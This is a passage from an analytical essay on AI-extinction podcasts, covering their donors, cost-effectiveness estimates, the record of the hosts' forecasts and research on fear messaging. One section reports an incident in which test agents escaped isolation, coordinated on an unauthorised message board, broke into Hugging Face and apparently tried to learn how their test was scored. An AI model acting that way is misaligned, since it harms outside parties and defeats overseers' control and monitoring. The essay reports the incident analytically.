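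Jess and Sophie's biggest hits have been short clips on subjects close to their viewers' lives. One about ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins had a million views, and one about a protest against AI at the premiere of an animated film had two million. Sophie thinks AI will kill people but won't wipe humanity out, so the show is less of an extinction podcast than Shapira's or Sherman's. Shapira presented the two women as a voice missing from the debate, but he gave no figures for how many of their followers are women. Watching a short clip takes far less time than watching an episode of *Doom Debates*, so two million views don't necessarily mean that the clip got more attention.

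### An unpaid host and one large donor

Shapira worked on *Doom Debates* without pay for its first year, living on savings and income from his coaching company. At one point he was spending about $250 a month, mostly his own money, on clips and thumbnail images. After a viewer gave him one Bitcoin, he hired his producer, Ori, straight away and paid professionals to build a studio.

Viewers have covered most of the costs since then. By September 2026, according to Doom Debates, they had donated more than $250,000:

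- one viewer gave $200,000;
- three others gave $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000;
- 22 gave between $1,000 and $5,000 each;
- 52 gave between $10 and $500 each.

Those bands add up to between about $268,000 and $381,000, so the largest donor provided between half and three-quarters of the total. The appeal Shapira published a few months earlier had put that donor's total at $150,000.

Doom Debates spends $150,000 a year on production: $120,000 on the producer's salary and the rest on interns and other help. YouTube adverts and Substack subscriptions bring in about $5,000 a year each, together roughly 7% of the budget. Shapira told the Frame fellows that he would need 25 times as many views to live on advertising, and that $10 subscriptions would never be enough. He therefore asks for at least $1,000 from anyone who wants to be a "mission partner". He has promised not to take any income from the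 show before 2028. If the money ran out, he would carry on alone with fewer and rougher episodes, so donations pay for better production and better-known guests.

Shapira has had less success with institutions. By February 2026 he had raised a few thousand dollars from users of Manifund, a website for funding such projects. He had also applied to the media programme of the Future of Life Institute, two of whose founders he knows personally, and it had shown interest but given nothing. He was about to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances. In April, Doom Debates announced that he was advising the fund on its grants as a "recommender" for its 2026 round, which was to give away $20–40 million. His September account of the show's income doesn't include a grant from the fund. But an advocate who helps distribute money in his own small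 field can affect whether rivals, allies and possible guests get funded, and he would need to stay out of any decision about his own show.

### For Humanity's funders

Sherman's operation grew much faster. Dads Against AGI reported raising about $30,000 in a year, mostly from listeners. By its later appeal, the AI Risk Network was spending about $50,000 a month on salaries, advertising and four podcasts. Besides *Warning Shots*, it was promoting *Unsafe Mode* for families, *Last Laugh* with comedians and *Am I?*, about whether AI could be conscious.

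The network had received $198,728 in all, enough for about four months at that rate. CAIS gave $160,000, four-fifths of the total, although it had dismissed Sherman as its spokesman. Berman gave $25,000 and other private donors gave about $14,000. The network doesn't date the CAIS grant, but Sherman announced his new non-profit, and said he had funding for it, only after the dismissal. CAIS may have decided that he could do useful work as long as he didn't speak in its name.

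Berman is also the PauseAI volunteer who went to Brussels with Sherman. None of this is secret, but someone who hears him on the podcast might not know he has helped pay for it.

Dads Against AGI had hoped for a million subscribers within six to nine months. The 200,000 in the network's job advertisement was a large increase, but only a fifth of that target.

### What donors reward

People who give money to prevent extinction want to hear that extinction is a serious possibility. Their comments on Shapira's appeal are mostly about his mission, and one wrote, "I want to help save the world." If he decided that P(doom) was 3%, they could reasonably give their money to something else. He would lose no income, but Ori could lose his job. Shapira knows where the budget comes from, so this can matter even if nobody threatens him.

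Institutions can influence a show in the same way. Shapira advised the Frame fellows to go back to funders who had turned them down and say, "Just tell me what's worth a grant to you." That is sensible fundraising advice, but a creator who follows it lets the funder decide what the programme should be.

Donors and viewers can also push for better debates. A commenter named Serhat suggested having each side end every episode by saying what evidence would change its mind, then publishing the answers and revisiting them later. Shapira agreed to try this with some guests. Other supporters praised him for the quality of the arguments, which gives him a reason to keep inviting strong opponents.

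Advertising wouldn't remove the problem, because it would reward whatever keeps the most people watching, including frightening titles. The most natural sponsors for a show about AI are also companies that sell it. Jess and Sophie told Shapira they had turned such sponsors down, even though they needed the money. Many small donations would be safer for *Doom Debates* than either arrangement, since no single person could end the producer's job by losing interest.

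### Putting a price on attention

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out how much attention a dollar buys on each channel. Abramovitch did most of the analysis. Chen is from Manifund, which also collects donations for *Doom Debates*. They modelled their approach on GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar.

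Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. They adjust it for quality and divide by cost:

**value per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

- **Qa** is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and higher for viewers with more influence, money or talent. An audience consisting only of the American president could score a billion.
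- **Qf** is fidelity, or how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Rob Miles scores 1. If a funder would swap two minutes of another video for one minute of his, that video scores 0.5.
- **Qm** is how closely the message matches the funder's own values, from 1 for exactly the right message to −1 for its opposite.

Cost includes the market value of any unpaid work, and income from adverts and sponsors reduces it. Where creators didn't supply their own data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33% of each video.

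The assumption that viewers watch 33% of a video matters a great deal for long podcasts. A 90-minute debate with 10,000 views would produce 297,000 viewer-minutes at that rate. Michaël Trazzi, who makes a podcast called The Inside View, said that people watched only about 12% of his most popular episodes, which would reduce the total to 108,000. At the 15% that Shapira reported in 2024, it would be 135,000. Shapira's later figure of 2,000 hours a video equals 120,000 viewer-minutes, so the lower percentages look more accurate for *Doom Debates*.

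If the debate cost $3,000 to make, each dollar bought 99 viewer-minutes on the high assumption and 36 on the low one. A funder might rate the audience at 6, the fidelity at 0.4 (Abramovitch's score for *Doom Debates*, according to Trazzi) and the alignment at 1, which would multiply those figures by 2.4, to about 238 and 86. A funder who only half agreed with the message would set alignment at 0.5 and get 119 and 43. An accelerationist could set it at −1 and get a negative result, meaning that the spending did harm.

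Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150–300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. A dollar spent promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8 unadjusted viewer-minutes, and a dollar spent paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10. Well-made videos of five to thirty minutes did best, as did channels that earned their own income.

*Doom Debates* came third from the bottom of his ranking. Michael Dickens, a reader who recalculated the results, got 8 views per dollar for the AI Risk Network and 1 for *Doom Debates*, the lowest of the ten entries. His other scores imply that the network was about average for viewer-minutes per dollar, while *Doom Debates* produced roughly an eighth of the average. Abramovitch said that counting the value of unpaid work had badly hurt Shapira's result. The network may have benefited from its adverts and Shorts, which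 can attract views cheaply without attracting many people who care about the subject.

*Doom Debates* would do better on its 2026 figures, with 20,000 hours of viewing a month and a production budget of $150,000 a year giving about 96 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. If Shapira's time is worth as much as the whole budget, that falls to 48, still several times what paid promotion buys. Neither figure includes people who listen outside YouTube.

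### The objections and the replies

Several creators disputed the data. Trazzi said that the viewing time for his TikTok clips was ten times too low and that he had done four weeks of paid work, not twelve. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, saying he had counted unpaid weeks as a cost for every creator. Miles complained that Abramovitch had overstated Miles's funding and left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computing channel. Miles estimated that these errors made him look at least twelve times less cost-effective than he was. Chen replied that the cost included income Miles could have earned elsewhere, which may explain part of the difference but doesn't account for the missing videos. An error of similar size in either podcast's figures could put *Doom Debates* ahead of the AI Risk Network.

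Trazzi also objected to counting views that channels had bought, since viewers who don't choose a video seldom respond to it. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes the price of the adverts, which is true but doesn't make the viewers equally valuable. Chen accepted that paid adverts normally reach less interested people and that the audience score should be lower for these viewers.

A more basic complaint is that a person's first minute of exposure is probably worth more than their hundredth. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour, although the hour produces more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about four million but said he would choose the hour if it reached five or six million people. He argued that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute clip, but he accepted that extra minutes are worth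 somewhat less. The two men disagreed mainly about how much less, and nobody had data on how quickly the value falls.

Shapira thought the calculation was unfair to young shows. He wanted it to include the chance that *Doom Debates* would become a major influence, and said that the chip maker Nvidia would also have scored badly in its first year. Abramovitch had left out future growth because every creator expects to grow. Dickens agreed with Shapira that most of the show's expected value lay in the chance of a breakthrough, but any show can claim such a chance, and its size is hard to estimate.

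Viewing of *Doom Debates* rose from about 2,900 hours a month in the summer of 2024 to over 20,000 two years later, growing roughly 2.6-fold each year. In 2026 Shapira predicted growth of 10 to 100 times within one to three years. At the old rate, the show's audience would grow tenfold in about two and a half years, which is within his range, but a hundredfold increase would take nearly five. Shapira's argument depends on the show being an exception, and although it has grown well, it is not one yet.

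Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that viewing time was the wrong thing to measure if funders want people to act. He cited a video that Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, made solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or more than one for every 40 views. ControlAI staff told him that their collaboration with Rational Animations had produced far fewer emails, although it had 1.4 million views. Trazzi suggested multiplying the score by the number of successful actions per view, then adjusting it for originality and for filling a gap left by other creators.

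Shapira would do badly on that measure, because he seldom asks viewers for anything specific. Trazzi admitted the measure could be short-sighted, since a video may start a career change that takes years. Chen also pointed out that an interview can be useful even if few people see it. When Vitalik Buterin came on *Doom Debates*, he had to think about his views and put them on the record, which could affect what he does with his money and influence.

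Surveys could help settle some of this. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public, said the group had surveyed people after they read or watched its material, and that on average 22% had changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk and kept the new view. In 2024 Shapira promised a potential donor that he would survey his listeners and count how many joined PauseAI's Discord through his show. His 2026 appeals include watch-hours, downloads and praise from viewers, but no results from the survey or the count.

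None of Abramovitch's three quality scores directly measures whether a video is accurate. Trazzi had included accuracy in his draft list of criteria before he saw the formula. Without an accuracy score, a misleading video that conveys a funder's favourite message could score higher than a careful one that leaves viewers less certain.

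## Whether urgency costs accuracy

Critics accuse people who warn about extinction of picking the most alarming evidence, presenting disputed forecasts as settled and rewarding whoever sounds most certain. A podcast host could do all of this without saying anything false. Sherman went at least seven months without a guest who rejected the danger, and in 2023 he told listeners that the makers of AI had no idea how to control it. Shapira gives opponents far more time, so the accusation of picking evidence applies less to him, but he uses episode titles to celebrate guests who become more worried.

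Most critics address the whole movement rather than these podcasts. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI companies. In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, Casado (2024) called for AI policy to be based on evidence, "not existential angst". The YouTuber Asian Dad Energy made a video called *AI Doomerism Is Getting Out of Control* and then debated Shapira, arguing that AI only parrots intelligence and "just can't" produce novel innovations. The links Shapira published with the debate include OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which suggests that sceptics can overstate their case too.

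### "Calibrated fear"

Shapira accepts part of the charge. "I'm kind of fear mongering," he told Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber on their joint episode in the summer of 2025. He said the world had "a major shortage of calibrated fear", meaning that people are much less afraid than the danger warrants. He compared humanity to a patient who has an infection but no fever. A fever is unpleasant but helps fight infection, and he thought a frightened public would demand strict rules for AI companies.

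He also rejects some frightening claims. He doesn't tell listeners that armed drones are going to slaughter them, because drones with an off button will "probably be fine". He thinks people who expect climate change to cause extinction are mistaken, since the best models make that very unlikely. But his fear of AI is calibrated only if his 50% estimate is about right, which is the point in dispute.

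Brodski mostly shares Shapira's view of the risk but objected to the effect on listeners. He had seen people fall into deep depression after accepting the case for doom, and he wanted a "low grade fever" that people could live with for years. Shapira called this "recoil exaggeration", meaning worrying more about the kick of a gun than about the target. He suspected the first people to join any group that predicts doom are those already drawn to it, and a wider public would cope better. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence.

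Shapira then asked Brodski whether he would snap his fingers if it made 95% of the world's people wake up with a P(doom) of 95%. Brodski said he might not. Shapira's own figure is 50%, so the snap would have made most people far more certain of doom than he is. Later in the conversation he changed the offer to giving everyone the figure he thinks is correct, and said he would accept it even if a fifth of them struggled to cope. The second offer is at least consistent with wanting people's fear to match the risk.

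### Casado in 2024, judged in 2026

Shapira has invited listeners to check one set of his claims. In July 2024 he recorded a long reply to an interview Casado had given to Nathan Labenz on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. In May 2026 he republished it as *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, asked whose claims had aged better, and said his own had been "aging well". Casado wasn't part of the recording, so Shapira had to guess Casado's replies to his objections.

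Casado argued that AI had made steady progress for about eighty years, and that people had taken each success for the arrival of AGI until they noticed how much was left to do. His main example was self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun's team won a desert race for driverless vehicles, and twenty years and nearly $100 billion later, Casado said, the economics of a driverless taxi were still three times worse than Uber's. He said Thrun's vehicle had covered 1,200 miles in 2003 or 2004, but the team won in 2005 on a course of about 132 miles. Shapira did not correct him, although the true distance would have helped Shapira's argument by making the progress since then look larger.

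Casado attributed the slow progress to a "heavy-tailed" universe. A few common requests account for most Google searches, but most distinct queries are unusual. A machine that learns the common cases can therefore do most of the work and still fail in most new situations. He thought language models produced something like an average of their training data and so would fail in those situations. "These things are good at 80% of stuff," he said, and the other 20% was the hard part.

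Shapira agreed that AI did better on problems that resembled its training data, but denied that the remaining problems were of a different kind. He said that people cope with unusual situations and that the human brain differs from an ape's by relatively few genetic changes, so AI might need only a few more ideas as important as those behind current models. He thought a self-driving car could never handle every situation without general intelligence, because it might meet a truck carrying traffic lights or have to argue with a stranger in the road.

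Shapira was closer to the truth about what AI would soon be able to do. He suggested that models failed partly because they couldn't look back over an answer and improve it. About six weeks later, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length and can catch some of its own mistakes before it answers. He also said that AI became unreliable when it had to chain several actions together. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures this by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete half the time. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and, by May 2026, at least sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. In a livestream that month, Shapira (2026) argued that METR's earlier extrapolation had come true. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the trend may not hold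 for other work. But Casado's description of language models as averaging machines now looks wrong, because averaging existing mathematics would not have disproved Erdős's conjecture.

Casado was more accurate about jobs. He said he hadn't seen an AI that could work as a general knowledge worker, but that "maybe it'll happen". Shapira agreed at the time that this was one of the last abilities AI lacked. By 2026 engineers were still supervising AI agents, though now twenty at once, as Jeffrey Ladish described on *For Humanity*.

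The record on cars is mixed too. Shapira thought self-driving that "actually works" was probably a couple of years away and would then easily repay the investment. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, according to its published data. It is still unclear whether the business will repay the billions invested, which was Casado's point.

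Shapira was right to expect fast progress, but he deserves little credit for timing. He complained that Casado hadn't gone on record with a prediction, then described his own as "a high uncertainty distribution". He said the last pieces might arrive in two months, two years or twenty, and at one point he allowed fifty. Nothing that could have happened by May 2026 would have contradicted that forecast.

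Shapira was also unfair to Casado on a point unrelated to forecasting. Casado used a statistical term, "kernel smoothing", for what language models do. Shapira called this a dog whistle for "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a machine that strings words together without understanding them, and compared Casado to a racist who uses a coded phrase to avoid a slur. Casado may have been wrong about the mathematics, but that doesn't justify the comparison. Listeners who laughed at it may also have missed Shapira's actual argument that a modern network does much more than take averages.

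### Forecasts with dates

Some of the hosts' other claims are easier to mark, because they said when to check.

| Claim | When | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment will rise by at least two percentage points by mid-2025 | 2023, Shapira | Failed |
| The same rise will come within about two years | Summer 2025, Shapira | Not yet due |
| *Doom Debates* viewing is doubling every three months | Summer 2025, Shapira | Did not continue |
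| Working self-driving cars are a couple of years away | July 2024, Shapira | True in some cities |
| Superintelligence needs only a few more ideas | July 2024, Shapira | Cannot yet be judged |
| Extinction could come "as soon as 2-10 years" | *For Humanity* listing | Cannot yet be judged |

Shapira volunteered the failed forecast on the joint episode. In 2023 he had heard from friends who were laying people off because chatbots could do most of the work, and he expected the unemployment rate to rise from about 4% to 6% by the middle of 2025. He told Brodski and Zuber that it had stayed the same. The official rate rose from 3.6% in June 2023 to 4.1% in June 2025, a quarter of the increase he had predicted, and these figures don't show how much of the rise came from AI.

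He then asked himself whether he would change his mind. "Nope," he said, and extended the deadline by two years, to mid-2027, before adding that it might be three, four or five years, which could push it to 2030. He deserves credit for bringing up a failure that few listeners would have remembered. But a prediction can't be proved wrong if the forecaster moves the date each time it passes.

One reason the forecast failed may be that a company whose staff work faster can produce more instead of employing fewer people. Shapira's own experience fits this. In March 2026 he said that Claude Code, a coding tool, had made him "700% faster" at his day job and that there were now "seven of me" at his company. He didn't describe the company as needing fewer people. But people often misjudge their own speed. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20%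 faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so Shapira may well be much faster, but the 700% figure is only his impression.

He was also too optimistic about his show. The same summer, he said *Doom Debates* had just passed 30,000 hours of viewing a month and was doubling every three months. He hoped for four more doublings, which would have brought it to 480,000 hours a month by mid-2026. In his fundraising appeal that September, he reported over 20,000 hours on YouTube, plus podcast downloads. The two figures may not cover the same platforms, but the growth didn't continue at the rate he described.

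The *For Humanity* tagline is much harder to check. If the "2-10 years" are counted from the podcast's launch in late 2023, they run from late 2025 to late 2033. The first date has passed without a disaster, but "as soon as" means only that disaster was possible by then. Mike Israetel similarly said in 2025 that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2026. Either man could be badly wrong about the danger without ever having to withdraw his statement.

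Surviving this long is also only weak evidence against Sherman's 75% estimate. If he had spread that probability evenly over the years from 2025 to 2033, he would have expected about a 9% chance of the disaster happening by late 2026. Since it hasn't happened, his estimate should fall only to about 72%. His latest timeline, two to five years from April 2026, still falls inside the original window, so he hasn't been pushing the date back. The tagline, however, appears in an undated listing, so new listeners will always read that extinction may be two years away.

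### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest support for the hosts' warnings came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

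This is strong evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its AI within the limits it has set. It also fits Shapira's claim to Brodski a year earlier that the internet is full of easy targets for an AI that can hack. It shows that agents will pursue a narrow goal by means their developers didn't intend, as the second step of the extinction argument requires.

The incident isn't evidence that extinction is likely. METR didn't find that the agents were trying to harm people or to seize power for its own sake. OpenAI contained them once it found out what they had done, whereas the hosts' argument requires a system that people could not have stopped. The incident also gives some support to both sides of Shapira's argument with Slava, the LessOnline challenger who expected people to monitor the messages that agents send one another. The agents found an unsupervised place to talk, which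 supports Shapira. But they left 70,000 items for investigators to read afterwards, so Slava was right that such systems are easier to inspect than a single mind.

### Can anyone put a number on doom?

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the philosophy podcast *Increments*, object to P(doom) itself and debated Shapira about it in November 2024. Both follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try hard to refute them, not when they assign probabilities to theories. A doctor who says that a drug works for 30% of patients has counted patients, but someone who gives a 50% chance of human extinction has no cases to count, because it has never happened. They argue that writing both as percentages makes a hunch look like a measurement, and that people then multiply and compare hunches as if they were data.

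Shapira answers as a Bayesian, for whom a probability measures how strongly someone believes a claim and should change by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Forecasters put odds on a presidential election even though nobody can rerun it a hundred times either, and good forecasters do well over many questions. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a hundred different events, about seventy of them should happen. Shapira had also told Theo Jaffee that people need numbers to make decisions.

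This is a good defence of probabilities in general, but it helps less with P(doom). Forecasters earn trust by being checked on many questions with known answers. Extinction is a single question, and if it happened, nobody would be alive to check the forecasts. A good record on other questions may not carry over, as the superforecasters' wrong forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad showed.

The spread of the figures also supports Chugg and Masrani. Shapira gives even odds, while Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999% means odds of about 100,000 to one. Under Bayes' rule, Shapira would need evidence about 100,000 times more likely in a doomed world than in a safe one to reach Yampolskiy's figure. The two men have read much the same research and accept much the same argument. Most of the gap must therefore come from how each judged that material, and the figures can't show whose judgment is better.

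The rule does give a clear answer about Shapira's failed forecast. Suppose that in 2023 he had thought it equally likely that AI would replace workers quickly or slowly. Suppose too that he gave the two-point rise in unemployment a 70% chance if it happened quickly and 5% if slowly. When no such rise came, his belief in quick replacement should have changed to:

**(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 24%**

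The inputs are invented, but his belief would move in the same direction with any inputs that made the rise more likely under quick replacement than without it. Extending the deadline may still be reasonable, but with less confidence. Shapira said he was doubling down. He was partly joking, but critics can easily fault a Bayesian for announcing that he won't update.

In a debate with Shapira, the programmer Casey Muratori discussed a way to avoid disputes over the exact probability of extinction. One segment covers the view that even a 0.1% risk is unacceptable, and the next compares Bayesian reasoning with a rule called "Tie Goes to the Catastrophe". Judging by its name, the rule would have people who can't settle which side is right act as though the danger were real. A 0.1% risk to eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths, so nobody needs to choose between 12% and 50%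 before asking for caution. But delay can be a catastrophe too. Ben Goertzel would say that people will die of diseases AGI could have cured, and the rule gives no way to decide which catastrophe matters more. Shapira and Muratori then discussed Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The comparison is fair for a one-in-a-billion risk, but people already pay to avoid 0.1% risks in cars and aircraft.

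P(doom) works better for questioning one person, as it did with Steven Bonnell, than for announcing a result in a title, as with the tenfold rise in Noah Smith's estimate.

### Does Shapira correct himself?

A host who argues from a fixed position can still be accurate if he corrects his mistakes. Israetel's second debate with Shapira came out on 12 May 2026. Four days later, Doom Debates released a livestream, recorded on 15 May, whose title included "Liron Caught Rationalizing!?" Rationalizing means looking for reasons to keep a belief one already holds, and Shapira's rationalist audience considers it the most serious fault.

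Few hosts would advertise such an accusation against themselves, and regular listeners could hear him respond to it within days. But the title is also good promotion. Its question mark leaves open whether he accepted the accusation, and only people who followed a livestream of more than two hours would find out. Someone who watched only the Israetel debate would not. A newspaper correcting a mistake would name the original claim, say what was wrong with it and attach the correction to the article.

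Shapira's other admissions meet part of that standard. He named his claim about unemployment and said it had failed, but he kept the belief behind it. David Duvenaud persuaded him to give up the belief that a generous basic income would make up for lost jobs. Shapira also told Brodski that his theory would be disproved if an AI could steer large projects better than the best humans and no sign of doom followed. That is a real test, but by his own account it might come too late to learn from.

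Sherman makes fewer checkable forecasts, so he has fewer to retract. His mistakes are more often guests' claims that he doesn't challenge, such as the comparison of Virginia's data centres with China's. These are harder for listeners to notice because nobody on the episode disputes them.

### Does fear put people off?

Two of Sherman's guests, Jacob Ward and Philip Trippenbach, warned campaigners against relying on fear of extinction. Sherman aired both warnings, so he doesn't suppress criticism of his method. Neither man was arguing about accuracy, and their advice could reduce it, because a campaigner who believes extinction is likely but talks only about jobs is hiding his main reason for campaigning.

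Ward worries about alienating people, and researchers have asked a related question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, which fits what Trippenbach found in search data.

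The experiments are evidence against the idea that Sherman's message crowds out other concerns. They are weaker evidence on whether it alienates people, because Hoes and Gilardi paid people to take part, whereas a podcast listener who feels alienated switches off. Spending two hours with a host they trust could also affect listeners more or less than reading a few headlines. Somebody who has already heard fifty episodes may not become much more concerned.

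Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, a fear appeal moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, with a typical person who received the frightening message scoring higher than about 61% of those who didn't. They found no conditions in which fear backfired, which is evidence against Ward's view and Brodski's, though they measured persuasion and behaviour, not despair.

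The details are less encouraging for the podcasts. Fear worked better when the message also told people they could do something effective about the danger, and when it asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. Unlike a smoker, who can book an appointment with a doctor, a listener who fears superintelligence can't protect himself. The hosts usually ask listeners to subscribe. The effect was also stronger in audiences with more women, and nearly all *Doom Debates* viewers are men. Siliconversations came much closer to what worked when it asked viewers to send one email to their representatives.
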